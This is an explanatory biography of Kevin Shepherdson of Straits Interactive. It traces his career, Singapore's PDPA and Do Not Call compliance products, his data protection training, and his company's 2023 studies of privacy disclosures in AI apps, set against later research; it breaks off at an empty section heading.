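# Kevin Shepherdson, founder and CEO of Straits Interactive: career and views on AI governance

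## Education, technology career and the founding of Straits Interactive, to 2014

Kevin Linus Shepherdson is a Singaporean businessman and the chief executive of Straits Interactive, a company that sells software, consulting and training to organisations that must comply with data protection law. He started it in 2013 with a former colleague, Alvin Toh. During the COVID-19 pandemic the company added a course on data ethics and AI governance, meaning the rules, roles, checks and records an organisation uses to control how it builds and uses AI. Since late 2022 it has also worked on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other material on request). Shepherdson speaks publicly on both subjects, and in June 2024 he sat on a panel about bias in AI at the Women's Forum (2024) in Singapore.

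Shepherdson, a data protection trainer, ended up speaking on AI partly because of Singapore law. Singapore has no statute written for AI. Its Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA) governs how private organisations collect, use and disclose personal data, and covers such data at every stage of an AI system's life, from training to daily operation, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Drew & Napier. A company that wants to feed customer records into an AI system is therefore likely to ask the people who already handle its PDPA compliance, who are Straits Interactive's customers.

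Shepherdson's own explanation is that he looks for trends that suit skills he already has. He recommended this approach in a 2021 interview, *Championing skills mastery in the Data Protection space*, published by DPEX Network, the company's professional community and website. He said he had done this with multimedia, because he could already write and play music, and again with data protection, when he saw countries passing privacy laws and predicted a shortage of people who understood them. His move into AI fits the same pattern.

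### From Creative Technology to Oracle

Almost everything known about Shepherdson's early career comes from him, through interviews and speaker profiles. FutureCIO's *Kevin Shepherdson* says he left university with degrees in English language, politics and information studies. The Women's Forum profile lists these as an arts and social science degree, majoring in English language, and a master's in information science. Neither profile names the university.

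His first employer was Creative Technology, a Singaporean company founded by Sim Wong Hoo in 1981. In the late 1980s, Creative released the Sound Blaster, an add-in card that let personal computers play music and game audio. Engadget's *The tech pioneer behind Sound Blaster has passed away* counts it among the first sound cards consumers could buy. According to Knight's *Creative Labs founder Sim Wong Hoo, creator of the Sound Blaster*, it did nearly everything the leading rival card did, added a game controller port, cost less, and soon outsold every other PC expansion card.

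Shepherdson says he contributed to the Sound Blaster's development. In CEO Insights Asia's interview *Kevin Shepherdson*, the fullest account of his career, he recalls performing a live sound simulation in front of Sim, the chief executive, at a distributor conference. He says the demonstration impressed Sim and led to important roles in product development. He gives no dates for this period, so he may have worked on the original card or later models. FutureCIO reports that he rose to senior manager and "head audio evangelist" (evangelists at technology companies demonstrate products to outsiders and argue for them).

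In 2001 he moved to Sun Microsystems, an American maker of servers and software, and by 2006 he was its director of marketing operations and intelligence. He built what he calls a Business Intelligence System, a type of software that combines sales and customer data to show managers which markets and campaigns bring in business. He told CEO Insights Asia that the system won him a Global Marketing Intelligence Excellence Award. APAC CIOOutlook's *Straits Interactive*, a 2017 trade profile, also calls him an award-winning marketing strategist at Sun, though such profiles probably draw on information supplied by the company.

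Oracle, the American database company, bought Sun in 2010. At Oracle, Shepherdson was senior director for demand generation and customer intelligence, and also senior director of market development. Demand generation is marketing that finds likely buyers and passes them to the sales staff. He says his demand generation job came with a $400 million sales target for Oracle Asia Pacific, but he does not say how much the company sold. He describes the merger as the hardest part of the period, because he had to manage redundancies and transfer a team's work from Singapore to Manila.

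He then briefly left corporate life. FutureCIO lists him as transformation strategist at Straits Consultancy and Publishing in 2012, a year before he founded Straits Interactive. By then he had spent about a decade in marketing that relied on customer data. No profile mentions any legal training, and when Singapore began to restrict telemarketing, he approached the new rules from the perspective of those who had to follow them.

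### The law that made the business possible

The PDPA binds every organisation that is not a public agency, including foreign ones, and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) enforces it. Chambers counts eleven main obligations in the current text. An organisation needs a person's consent before it collects, uses or discloses personal data, unless an exception applies, and it must tell the person what the data is for. It may use the data only for purposes a reasonable person would find appropriate. On request, it must show people their data and correct mistakes. It must keep the data accurate and secure, delete data it no longer needs, and make sure data sent abroad gets comparable protection. Parliament later added a duty to report serious breaches, which took effect in February 2021, so companies in 2014 had somewhat fewer obligations.

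The last obligation, accountability, requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. It must therefore appoint a data protection officer (DPO), who is responsible for its compliance, and publish the DPO's business contact details. Complying with the Act is largely administrative work: writing policies, recording what data the organisation holds and where it goes, answering customers' requests, training staff and preparing for a breach. The Act thus required a great many companies to fill a role for which few people were prepared. Years later, Yeong Zee Kin, then deputy commissioner of the PDPC, told Navarro in *The driving force behind personal data protection* that the commission was continually building up DPOs' skills so that organisations could manage personal data themselves. Training DPOs later became a large part of Shepherdson's business.

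However, the Act first affected businesses through its rules on telephone marketing. On 2 December 2013 the commission opened the Do Not Call registry, where people can list their numbers free of charge to opt out of marketing messages (PDPC, *Do Not Call Registry Opens for Registration*, 2013). Businesses had to respect the registry from 2 January 2014, and the Act came into full force on 2 July. By the afternoon of 2 January the registry held around 400,000 numbers, in a country of about 5.3 million people. Battersby (2014) reported in *Singapore stop cold calling register ups numbers* that three quarters of those who had signed up had blocked voice calls, text messages and faxes alike.

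The Do Not Call Registry has separate registers for calls, texts and faxes, and a marketer must check the right one. The estate agents' regulator, CEA, describes the procedure as of December 2020 in *Check the Do Not Call Registry Before Sending Marketing Messages* (2020). The sender opens an account, submits a list of numbers and learns which of them appear on which register. The results are valid for 30 days, after which the sender must submit the list again. The rules also cover messages sent to a Singapore telephone number through WhatsApp and similar applications. Every message must identify the sender and give contact details, and callers may not conceal their number.

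Suppose an estate agent has 500 phone numbers and wants to advertise a new block of flats. Sixty of these people have agreed in writing to receive marketing calls and texts from the agent, who may therefore contact them even if they are on the registry. The agent checks the other 440 numbers against the registry on 1 March and finds 90 on the text register and 110 on the voice register, with some on both. The agent may now text 350 of the 440 and call 330. Including the 60 who consented, that makes 410 people to text and 390 to call. Someone who has blocked only calls may still receive the text. If the developer postpones the launch to mid-April, the results will have expired and the agent has to check all 440 numbers again, because any of these people may have registered since.

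An exemption reduced the work slightly. In the last days of 2013, the commission was defending an order that let firms text or fax existing customers under certain conditions, according to The Straits Times' *Do-Not-Call exemption 'gives consumers options'* (2013). Angie Tay, vice-chairman of the association that represents call centres, welcomed the order because checking too many lists would add to labour costs. Ngiam Shih Tung, an engineer, objected that consumers wanted certainty that businesses would not message them without explicit consent. The order did not cover voice calls or messages to people who were not existing customers, and new property launches depend heavily on both.

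Estate agents had particular reason to worry because the duty could fall on them personally. Under the commission's draft guidelines for the property trade, salespersons might count as organisations separate from their agencies. The law firm WongPartnership addressed this point in its response to the draft. In September 2014 the commission announced that it would take a salesperson at the agency Huttons Asia to court (PDPC, *Property Salesperson to be Charged for Breaching the Do Not Call Requirements*, 2014). The salesperson faced up to 27 counts of failing to check the registry before sending messages, according to Out-Law News' *New warning over telemarketing in Singapore as salesperson faces charges*.

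### Spider Gate and the founding of the company

In an article for The Manila Times (2023), Shepherdson wrote that the managing director of a real estate company, whom he does not name, asked for help in 2013 with the coming Do Not Call rules, and that he and Toh, a former colleague at Sun, then started Straits Interactive. Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language daily, published an interview with him on 4 January 2024. The company's English summary, DPEX Network's *Founder of Singapore's first privacy management software company* (2024), says he stumbled on the opportunity while training estate agents. The two accounts are compatible, since the firm may have asked for help and he may have noticed, while teaching its agents the rules, that they would never keep up with the checking.

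The product was Spider Gate, an application that automatically compared an agent's numbers with the registry. Shepherdson writes in the full text of his Manila Times article, republished by DPEX Network as *From New Regulations to Generative AI* (2023), that people previously had to do this by hand. That period can only have been very short, because the registry did not open until December 2013, and by then at least one customer had been installing the software for months.

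That customer was the estate agency Savills, which had close to 1,000 agents in Singapore. *Savills ready for Do-Not-Call rules* (Batt, 2013), published on 11 December 2013, reported that Savills had spent six months putting Spider Gate in place and was rolling it out to be ready for January. Straits Interactive and a law firm, Samuel Seow Law Corporation, had also audited how Savills and its agents handled personal data. The article describes the audit as independent, but Straits Interactive also made the software that Savills was adopting.

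By September 2014 a second agency, PropNex, was encouraging its agents to subscribe to Spider Gate, which screened the contact lists on their mobile phones. About 1,000 had subscribed, according to PropNex's chief executive, quoted by Bee (2014) in *Real estate firms provide training on data protection*. PropertyGuru's *Exodus of property agents* (2014) gives the official count of PropNex salespersons that month as 5,685, so between a sixth and a fifth of them were paying for the service. Agents at ERA, the largest agency, sent their lists to an outside vendor instead. Each check cost money, and ERA's Eugene Lim admitted to Channel NewsAsia (2014), in *Training on data protection in place at real estate firms*, that some agents might cut corners by checking only once, a problem that a subscription to Spider Gate addressed.

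It could not force anyone to use it. PDPC's decision in *Wee Jing Kai Leon* (2023) concerned a PropNex salesperson who had gathered 2,918 telephone numbers over the years. Ten people had complained of unwanted marketing texts to numbers on the text register.

No independent source confirms how much money Spider Gate made. Shepherdson told Lianhe Zaobao that he had hoped for a few hundred dollars a month and, in DPEX Network's translation, "didn't expect that we would make 1 million in the first year". He told CEO Insights Asia that revenue had passed a million dollars by the end of the first year. Neither statement specifies the currency. Press reports show that the product found buyers quickly, but they give no price. If every Savills agent and all the PropNex subscribers had paid, there would have been about 2,000 users, and each would have had to pay about $500 over the year to bring in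 a million dollars. Businesspeople who live on commissions might well pay that to stay out of court, and there may have been other customers.

It is also a little uncertain whether the company or the software came first. In the CEO Insights Asia interview, the software's success "sparked" the founding of the company, whereas in the Manila Times article the company developed the software after it was founded. The second order fits the dates better, because Straits Interactive was already working for Savills under its own name in 2013, before the Do Not Call rules took effect and before Spider Gate could have completed a year of sales under them.

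The company also claims that Spider Gate was first. Shepherdson calls it the country's first Do Not Call app, and the company, in its summary of the Lianhe Zaobao interview, calls it the first solution of its kind in Singapore. The closest outside support comes from George Tan of Savills, who told Batt he believed the agency's combined approach was a first for the Singapore property industry. Tan was a customer, and he was speaking only about his own agency's programme and one industry. The software was certainly early, since Savills was installing it before the registry opened, but none of the reports compares it with rival products or gives their launch dates.

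Sources disagree on whether Shepherdson is the founder or a co-founder. The government list *Recipients of SkillsFuture Fellowships 2021* (SkillsFuture Singapore, 2021) and Human Resources Online's *2026 Speaker's Profile* (2026) give his title as "CEO and Founder". New in Asia's *Kevin Shepherdson Leads the Charge on AI, Data, & Digital Talent* (2025) gives it as "Co-Founder and CEO", and the company's summary of the Lianhe Zaobao interview also calls him a co-founder. "Co-founder" is more accurate, because he says he and Toh started the company together.

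TechLaw.Fest's conference profile *Mr Alvin Toh* gives Toh the same title and also lists him as chief marketing officer and head of international operations. He holds an executive MBA from Rutgers University, and before 2013 he helped small and medium-sized enterprises with their marketing. So both founders had made their living from the activity that the registry restricts. Shepherdson also mentions a third business partner, Celine Chew, to CEO Insights Asia, but by first name only. He does not say when Chew joined or what part Chew played in the founding.

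## Data protection training, books and professional roles, 2014 to 2022

In 2014, as the PDPA came into full force, Straits Interactive expanded its work from telemarketing to the rest of the Act. By November it was selling consultancy and on-site audits, training, Spider Gate and a new Data Protection Management System (DPMS), according to *International Association of Privacy Professionals, NTUC's Employment and Employability Institute* (2014). The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which certifies people who work in privacy, issued this press release jointly with the company and a trade union's employment institute. According to the release, Straits Interactive had developed Spider Gate with another firm, Hoiio. Shepherdson does not mention this in his own accounts.

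### Making compliance routine

Shepherdson thought companies relied too much on lawyers for privacy. In his 2023 Manila Times article, which DPEX Network republished, he wrote that many approached privacy law "from a legal perspective", whereas his company advocated "operational compliance". By this he meant that staff follow the law in their daily work instead of just having policies that require it.

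In DPEX Network's *Spotlight on Lyn Boxall* (2021), Boxall, a lawyer who has worked with Shepherdson since 2015, gives the example of a clinic that had trained its receptionist to mention the PDPA but not to put completed forms out of sight. The receptionist said something about the law when she handed Boxall a registration form, which impressed Boxall. After filling in the form at the counter, Boxall turned it over and found the previous patient's completed form, with another patient's underneath.

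Others shared Shepherdson's view. The IAPP already had one certificate for knowledge of privacy law and another, the Certified Information Privacy Manager (CIPM), for running a privacy programme. In a press release from SMU Academy (2018), the training arm of Singapore Management University (SMU), Yeong Zee Kin of the PDPC said that data protection was more than "check-list compliance with the law". The regulator now gives similar advice in PDPC's *Guide to Developing a Data Protection Management Programme* (2023), which tells organisations to turn legal requirements into policies and practices and then monitor whether these work. The view also suited Straits Interactive, whose founders came from marketing, because if compliance is mostly a matter of routine, clients need software and training more than legal opinions.

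DPMS was online software for data protection officers (DPOs). IAPP's *Straits Interactive introduces ASEAN's first privacy compliance management platform* reports that the company based it on the association's four-stage model of a privacy programme (assess, protect, sustain and respond). A DPO could use it to list the organisation's personal data, assess risks, work through checklists and assign tasks. A dashboard showed how far the organisation complied with the laws of different Asia-Pacific countries, according to APAC CIOOutlook. Other firms contributed, including Nymity, which supplied templates and legal updates, and IBM, which hosted the system.

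The training followed much the same sequence. SMU Academy's outline for a DPO module begins with an inventory of personal data, then covers policies, sustaining compliance and responding to a breach. The company's own hands-on course included practice on the software.

Suppose the clinic in Boxall's story became a client. The DPO, perhaps the clinic manager, would first list the personal data it holds, such as registration forms, test results and staff files. For each item, the manager would record where the clinic keeps it, who can see it, who receives it outside the clinic and when it is destroyed. A consultant walking through the premises might then notice the forms on the counter. The risk is high because the forms contain medical details that any patient can read. An easy control is for the receptionist to put each form in a drawer as soon as the patient returns it. The manager adds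 this to the reception instructions, trains the staff and sets a monthly reminder in the software to check the counter. If a form still goes missing, the manager has a written plan that covers how to find out what happened and whom to tell.

In September 2019 the company and SMU Academy began to sell these services as one package, which Singapore Management University announced in *SMU and Straits Interactive launch Data Protection Trustmark service* (2019). The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, created the Trustmark to certify organisations with sound data protection practices. The package included a two-day course, advice on the PDPA, software and an assessment by an outside body that the agency had appointed. Training for ten people, consultancy and the assessment cost from S$4,000 after government subsidies. The company's consultants helped clients assess themselves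 and fix whatever the assessor found, but the assessor judged whether clients met the standard, which gave them a more independent check than Savills had in 2013.

Consulting and training also brought each other business. Shepherdson told APAC CIOOutlook in 2017 that many clients later got certified, and that people who had taken the courses became corporate clients. The magazine reported about 300 clients. According to FutureCIO, he has advised more than 50 listed and multinational companies. Both figures probably come from the company.

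The company says DPMS, like Spider Gate, was the first of its kind. Shepherdson calls it Singapore's first privacy management software, and SecurityBrief Asia's *Straits Interactive launches AI-driven data protection platform* repeats the claim for DPOinBOX, apparently a later name for the same product. The IAPP was more careful and attributed the claim of an ASEAN first to the company. None of these sources compares the software with its rivals.

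### Boxall, Hioe and the privacy breaches books

Shepherdson told CEO Insights Asia that he brought in Boxall, a privacy lawyer, and William Hioe, a "former regulator", because people often saw privacy as a legal matter. He wanted them to connect the legal side of compliance with the operational side.

Boxall had the legal credentials that the founders lacked. She had been regional general counsel for Visa in Asia Pacific, according to Global Law Experts, a directory of lawyers. She lost her job in a 2009 restructuring, and when the PDPA arrived in 2013 she volunteered to help charities set up data protection processes. She opened a law firm in March 2015 and wrote the data protection volume of *Halsbury's Laws of Singapore*, a standard legal reference work, according to IAPP's *Lyn Boxall LLC*. She had spent most of her career inside companies, and she told DPEX Network that Shepherdson's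 operational focus matched her interest in making the law work for a business.

Hioe's background was in government technology. He had been an assistant director in the defence ministry's computer organisation and then senior director of strategic planning at the Infocomm Development Authority (IDA) and its predecessor, according to the trainers' biographies in DPEX Network's *Certified Information Privacy Professional/Asia (CIPP/A)*. The IDA regulated telecommunications and developed data policy, as IDA's *CVs and Photos of Mr Steve Leonard and Ms Jacqueline Poh* confirms, but "former regulator" is a generous description of Hioe, because his job was planning and the biography does not mention any work enforcing privacy law. He knew how large public bodies plan and run their information systems, which was useful to a company selling procedures.

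The three wrote *88 Privacy Breaches to Beware Of*, which Marshall Cavendish published on 3 May 2016. Twelve days earlier, the PDPC had published its first enforcement decision under the Act's data protection rules, fining the karaoke company K Box $50,000. Boxall recalls that businesses had not taken compliance seriously until then.

The book is a manual for people without legal training. Its early sections follow personal data through an organisation, from collection to use, and each short chapter covers one mistake. In a chapter on lucky draws, the authors question why organisers need so much information about entrants. Another covers digital copiers, many of which keep images of documents on an internal disk that an office may forget to erase before returning the machine.

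The second edition, published in 2018, raised the number in the title to 99 (Shepherdson, Hioe and Boxall, *99 privacy breaches to beware of*). Boxall says nearly all the added chapters concerned technology that already existed in 2016 but had since become mainstream. According to the publisher, the book draws on case studies and the authors' own on-site audits, and has a checklist in every chapter. The authors argue that breaches happen even in organisations with all the required policies, because staff do not carry them out. Audits are a good source for such a book because they can uncover bad habits that have not yet caused a reported breach. But they cannot show how common each failing is, and the companies that paid for an audit may not have been typical.

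Shepherdson told CEO Insights Asia that the book had gained international recognition. Lawyers in Melbourne and Kuala Lumpur endorsed the first edition, as did Terry McQuay and Steven Miller, who were closer to the company. McQuay was president of Nymity, which supplied templates for DPMS, and Miller was a dean at SMU, which became the company's main training partner. Several speaker profiles name Shepherdson as the author without mentioning Hioe or Boxall.

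### Professional roles

Shepherdson is a certified IAPP member and trainer. The company's biography lists five IAPP titles: the CIPM, a certificate in privacy technology, certificates in Asian and European privacy law, and Fellow of Information Privacy, which the association awards to experienced holders of its certificates. His publisher, Marshall Cavendish, describes him as an authorised IAPP trainer. He told New in Asia in 2025 that he kept up with his field partly through "my role in IAPP", but did not say what the role was. He may have meant his training work, as no source places him on an IAPP board or committee.

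The company, an IAPP partner, brought CIPM training to Singapore in November 2014. The three-day course cost $3,500, including the examination, with a subsidy of up to $360 for citizens and permanent residents. The IAPP's directory now lists the company as one of 15 official training partners in the Asia-Pacific region, and also lists it under Ghana. The Women's Forum calls Shepherdson "the official APAC trainer" for the IAPP, but "an official trainer" would be more accurate.

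The company has a stronger position in training for the IAPP's certificate in Asian privacy law. The IAPP's *CIPP/A* page lists Straits Interactive as the only provider, but the association's directory also lists two Indian firms, Arrka and Privacy Virtuoso Global. One of the two pages is probably out of date.

The Open Compliance and Ethics Group (OCEG) certifies people in governance, risk management and compliance. According to Straits Interactive's biography of him, Shepherdson holds OCEG's professional certificate and is an official OCEG trainer. In 2017, APAC CIOOutlook described the company as an authorised regional training partner. These claims are plausible, but they all come from the company or from profiles that probably relied on it.

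SMU has confirmed its partnership with Straits Interactive several times. In July 2018, SMU Academy and the company announced two advanced certificates that together led to an advanced diploma. They also announced a six-month programme to train mid-career workers as data protection officers. They hoped to recruit retired police officers, whose investigative experience would help them deal with data breaches. Shepherdson helped to design courses, and DPEX Network's *Data Protection Risks and Audit Management* names him as a trainer on one module. SMU's announcements identify him as the chief executive of a partner company and do not mention a university post.

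The Data Protection Excellence (DPEX) Network began with the same announcement. The Straits Times' *Data protection training gets boost* (2018) described it as a source of courses and materials that smaller companies could use to train their own DPOs. The 2018 reports show that the network existed before the pandemic, so Shepherdson was probably thinking of its expansion when he later wrote that the company created it during the pandemic to keep serving clients and graduates. During that expansion, members shared job listings, articles and videos, and the network held monthly webinars. He calls it Asia's largest community of data protection, privacy and governance professionals, while the Women's Forum profile describes it as the largest privacy network in ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. Neither gives a membership figure.

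His work for regulators was also mostly training. SkillsFuture Singapore, the government's adult training agency, confirms that data protection regulators in ASEAN countries engaged him to share his expertise, but does not name them. Shepherdson identifies one, the National Privacy Commission of the Philippines, whose deputy commissioner, Dondi Mappa, invited the company to train his team. The company later supplied trainers for the commission's programme on accountability, compliance and ethics. This work gave Shepherdson regular contact with officials, but he did not hold an official position himself.

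### The SkillsFuture Fellowship and the training figures

On 10 December 2021 President Halimah Yacob presented Shepherdson with a SkillsFuture Fellowship, a national award for Singaporeans in any occupation who have mastered a skill and who mentor others. Eighteen people received fellowships that year, including a film composer and a bus technician. DPEX Network called the award "the nation's highest accolade", but SkillsFuture Singapore's *18 Singaporeans and 11 employers receive Singapore's highest accolade for skills mastery* (2021) describes the fellowships and a parallel award for employers more narrowly, as the country's highest accolade for skills mastery and skills development. The fellowship was not an assessment of his views on privacy or AI.

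The agency's citation credits Shepherdson with co-designing 17 data protection courses with SMU over three years. Later figures, all from Shepherdson himself, are higher. In August 2023 he wrote that the company had more than 40 courses in data protection and data governance, with partners including SMU and universities in Thailand and the Philippines. In CEO Insights Asia he seems to attribute the 40 to the SMU partnership alone. In July 2025 he told New in Asia that the company had launched over 30 advanced certificate and diploma programmes at SMU. The company may well have added courses after 2021, but these totals probably mix single modules with whole programmes and SMU's courses with those of other partners. The figure of 17 is the best documented, because a government agency published it and said what it covered.

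The number of people trained is harder to establish. According to Marshall Cavendish's author note, Shepherdson has trained over 10,000 participants. He gave New in Asia the same number for Singapore alone, but he had been asked how many professionals he had "trained or influenced", and his answer included consulting and public speaking, so it could count people who only heard him speak at a conference. The only figure from a partner is much smaller. SMU Academy said in July 2018 that its hands-on DPO course had trained close to 500 undergraduates and other individuals. The company had also been training people elsewhere since 2014, so a total of 10,000 by 2025 is possible, but would require training about 900 people a year.

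### The pandemic and the first AI governance course

Shepherdson says COVID-19 interrupted the company's growth and forced it to turn to data governance, which covers how an organisation manages all its data, not only personal data. A DPO mainly asks whether the organisation may use personal data and how to protect it. Data governance also deals with questions such as who is responsible for each set of data, whether it is accurate and what the business wants to do with it. Shepherdson saw a need for this because, as he said in 2021, many companies had rushed to digitalise their work during the pandemic without thinking about privacy and security.

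The change was less sudden than he suggests. By 2017 clients were already using the company's software for information security and business continuity, and the company had extended its advice and audits to cover these areas. It also sold a second system, GRACIAs, for governance, risk assessment, compliance and internal audit. The pandemic probably sped up a move that the company's customers had started.

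During this period, Straits Interactive and SMU Academy introduced a course called Data Ethics and AI Governance. Shepherdson told CEO Insights Asia that they were among the first to offer such a course. That claim is hard to test because he gives no launch date and no one else has described the course as an early one. If his chronology is right, he was selling training in AI governance before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

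## The turn to generative AI, 2022 to 2025

Straits Interactive rebuilt its business around generative AI soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the end-of-year essay *2025* (2025), Shepherdson recalled that the company had decided to "evangelise the value" of the technology, especially the productivity it could bring, before arguing for managing its risks. He credited this decision with turning the company into an education technology business.

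He gave more of his reasoning in *Tapping the Value of Generative AI without the Risks* (2023), an essay about the company's first generative AI product. He thought generative AI clearly made people more productive, but that worries about privacy, security and ethics overshadowed this benefit, and that employees feared for their jobs. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have little money to spare, might therefore not adopt it. A consultant who began with the dangers would make them more hesitant. Starting with the benefits also suited Straits Interactive, which was about to sell AI software.

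Shepherdson's public statements in 2023 mostly took the opposite order, with risks before benefits. In an April webinar with Boxall, he demonstrated how ChatGPT could imitate someone's writing for a scam and told the audience to expect more data breaches, according to DPEX Network's *Unlocking the Power of Generative AI and Navigating AI Governance* (2023). In June he gave a newspaper interview that was almost entirely about risks, and over the summer his company researched the privacy failings of AI apps. Reporters would ask a data protection specialist about dangers, and he may have been more upbeat with clients. Even so, the benefits-first approach appears mainly in the company's products and courses from late 2023 onwards, and his later account probably makes the sequence neater than it was.

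### The June 2023 interview

In The Sun Malaysia's *Address privacy, security risks when exploring use of AI*, Shepherdson said he expected leaks to become more common as companies connected chatbots to their own data. He also expected criminals to write more convincing phishing messages, which trick people into sending money or revealing passwords. A criminal could copy someone's Facebook posts, have ChatGPT learn the style, and write to that person's family. Posts about an upcoming holiday would make the message more convincing. In Australia, "Hi Mum" scammers were already posing as a son or daughter who had lost a wallet and phone while travelling. He also warned about deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of real people.

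Another of his examples came from his own review of the European Union's draft AI Act. He asked ChatGPT for help, and it invented an article of the law and a web address for it. Shepherdson thought the problem would be hard to solve, and advised users to learn to write better prompts. Better prompts may make such errors rarer, but checking each citation against the law itself is more dependable.

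He then argued that existing data protection law covers much of this, citing the PDPA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). He said that consent, purpose limitation and especially accuracy should apply to generative AI, as well as the duty to keep data secure, which people usually think of first.

If a recruitment agency pastes applicants' CVs into a chatbot to rank them, the PDPA requires it to have the applicants' consent, or an exception, and a reasonable purpose. The agency must keep the CVs secure and, if the chatbot's servers are abroad, ensure comparable protection there. If the chatbot wrongly reports a gap in someone's employment and the agency relies on it, the agency may have breached its duty of accuracy.

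The agency could have met every one of these duties and the chatbot might still rank graduates of one university lower for no good reason. Shepherdson said that neither AI laws nor data protection laws could cover every scenario, and that companies would have to rely on ethical principles for the rest. His own example of a made-up article of the AI Act supports this, because the article contains no personal data and so falls outside data protection law.

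He compared these ethical principles to data protection principles, but the comparison is weak on enforcement. Data protection principles are part of a statute, and a regulator can fine those who ignore them, as the PDPC fined K Box. An ethical principle binds a company only if the company writes it into its policies and contracts and checks that staff follow it. Shepherdson had been telling clients to do the same with privacy law since 2014.

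### The study of 100 Android apps

Shepherdson also advised readers of The Sun to study an AI provider's privacy policy before sharing data. That summer the DPEX Centre, his company's research arm, examined AI apps' privacy disclosures. One of its two studies covered 100 Android apps, which the researchers found by searching Google Play for "ChatGPT". Together, the apps had 44 million downloads. Small developers had built them on OpenAI's models through its application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and Shepherdson calls such apps "clone apps".

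Each app's page on Google Play has a Data safety section, in which the developer declares what data the app collects and shares. The researchers compared this with a separate list of the permissions the app may request, such as access to the camera or contacts. According to WealthBriefingAsia's *Singapore-Based Study Flags AI-Linked Privacy Worries* (2023), the developers of 46 apps declared that the apps collected no personal data, yet 29 of these apps requested at least one permission that would let them collect some. The study also found that developers declared that 68% of the apps shared no personal data with third parties, which the researchers considered a direct contradiction of the apps' use of OpenAI's API. The listings for 42% of the apps stated that users' data could not be deleted.

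An app can have permission to access data without collecting it. For example, a chatbot might request the microphone so that users can dictate questions, and the phone might turn the speech into text without sending the recording anywhere. Google gives this kind of on-device processing as one reason an app's permissions and its declarations can differ.

The researchers could have made a stronger argument, and they probably understated the problem. Google tells developers that collecting data means transmitting it off the user's device, and it lists chat content among the types of data to declare. An app that uses OpenAI's models has to send the user's question off the phone, which requires no permission for the microphone, camera or contacts. "No data collected" therefore looks wrong for most of the 46 apps, including the 17 that requested no suspicious permission. The main exception is for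 data kept in memory only long enough to answer the request, so it would not cover an app that stored conversations on its server.

It overstated the problem of sharing. Google does not count a transfer as sharing if it goes to a service provider that processes the data on the developer's behalf and under its instructions, and OpenAI may well qualify when it answers a question for an app. Google also exempts transfers that users start themselves and would reasonably expect, which might apply to an app that advertises ChatGPT. A "no sharing" label can therefore be correct under Google's rules even though the user's words go to OpenAI. The label would be wrong if OpenAI used the text for its own purposes, or if the app also sent data to advertisers.

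Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, had already criticised the exemption in February 2023, when it reported that nearly 80% of the apps it had reviewed carried labels that were false or misleading when compared with their privacy policies. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023) examined the code of popular apps that reported no sharing and found that 42% contained at least one outside component for advertising or analytics. These studies support the DPEX Centre's point that users should not trust the labels, and Google says its review is not designed to verify them. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) noted that still nobody systematically checked labels or privacy policies against what apps did.

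Finding out what an app does requires watching the data it sends. Top10VPN's *Rise of the ChatGPT Clones*, an investigation that began in ChatGPT's first months, captured the apps' network traffic. Most sent out details of the user's device, such as screen size and network operator, which together can identify a phone. None appeared to be outright malicious.

### The study of 113 desktop apps

The DPEX Centre's other study ran from May to July 2023 and covered 113 desktop apps, including clone apps, products from leading AI companies, and existing software that had added AI features. The researchers chose the apps from recommendations, reviews and advertisements, so the sample represents apps that were getting attention, not AI apps in general. Nearly half came from North America and a fifth from the EU. Boxall was on the research team.

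According to Tech Wire Asia's *Do AI applications meet GDPR regulations transparency standards* (2023), 12% of the apps had no published privacy policy, and 35% did not state how long they kept data. Only one app explained whether AI influenced decisions about users' data. In the study, 63% of the apps cited the GDPR, but only 32% appeared to fall under it. Of the apps to which it seemed relevant, 48% complied.

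It is unclear whether the 32% is a share of all 113 apps or only of the 71 that cited the GDPR. Shepherdson implies in his November essay that it is a share of all 113, which would put 36 apps under the GDPR, but no whole number out of 36 rounds to 48%. A share of the 71 seems more likely, because 23 apps would then fall under the GDPR, and if 11 of those complied, the rate rounds to 48%. Either way, the study found GDPR failings in only about 12 to 19 of the 113 apps.

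The Daily Guardian's headline, *New research reveals majority of AI applications fall short of GDPR*, is misleading because the majority was a narrow one and only of the apps subject to the GDPR. The study had better evidence for its claim that most apps were not open about AI. It found that 64% were unclear about which models they used, and fewer than 10% disclosed their use of AI or the source of their models.

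Boxall thought it significant that so many developers cited the GDPR without understanding when it applies outside the EU. Some surely did misunderstand it, but a developer whose app is available worldwide might also cite it as a precaution, because the law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

The study also served as marketing. The Daily Guardian's article, which reads like a press release, ends by promoting a new company course, Certified AI Business Professional, as a response to the findings. Three months later Shepherdson used both studies to argue for the company's new software. A company that sells training in AI risks benefits from alarming results. That does not make the numbers wrong, but the errors in the sharing claim and the GDPR headline both make the apps look worse.

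### A larger, peer-reviewed comparison

Much better evidence came later from a related kind of app, GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that people can build without coding skills and publish in OpenAI's store. A GPT can connect to outside services through "actions", and its creator lists the information each action sends. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026), published in the privacy journal PoPETs, analysed 5,286 GPTs with actions.

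The researchers labelled 775 of these pieces of information by hand and trained a program to classify all 44,102. About 35% were personal or otherwise sensitive, and 11.5% could capture the user's whole message or conversation. They then compared the data each GPT sent with the privacy policy its creator had linked. The policy fully covered the data for only 15% of GPTs and partly covered it for 43%. For another 38%, the policy was missing, broken or irrelevant. Of the 792 GPTs with full coverage, 753 sent no personal data, and only 39 sent personal data and disclosed all of it.

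The researchers also set up three small services to see what data arrived. One was modelled on a GPT whose creator had asked the model to mask names before sending the user's message, but the full message arrived unmasked. Although the test covered only three cases, it showed data leaving, which the DPEX Centre's comparison of permissions could not show.

The results support the DPEX Centre's broad conclusion that many small AI developers handle privacy disclosure badly, and Boxall's suspicion that developers were relying on automatic policy generators. Carrillo and colleagues traced 379 policy links to a single generator, and found 142 that led to a Canadian government website. The results cannot confirm the DPEX Centre's percentages, because the researchers studied different products, collected about a year later, and measured disclosure differently.

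### How Capabara works

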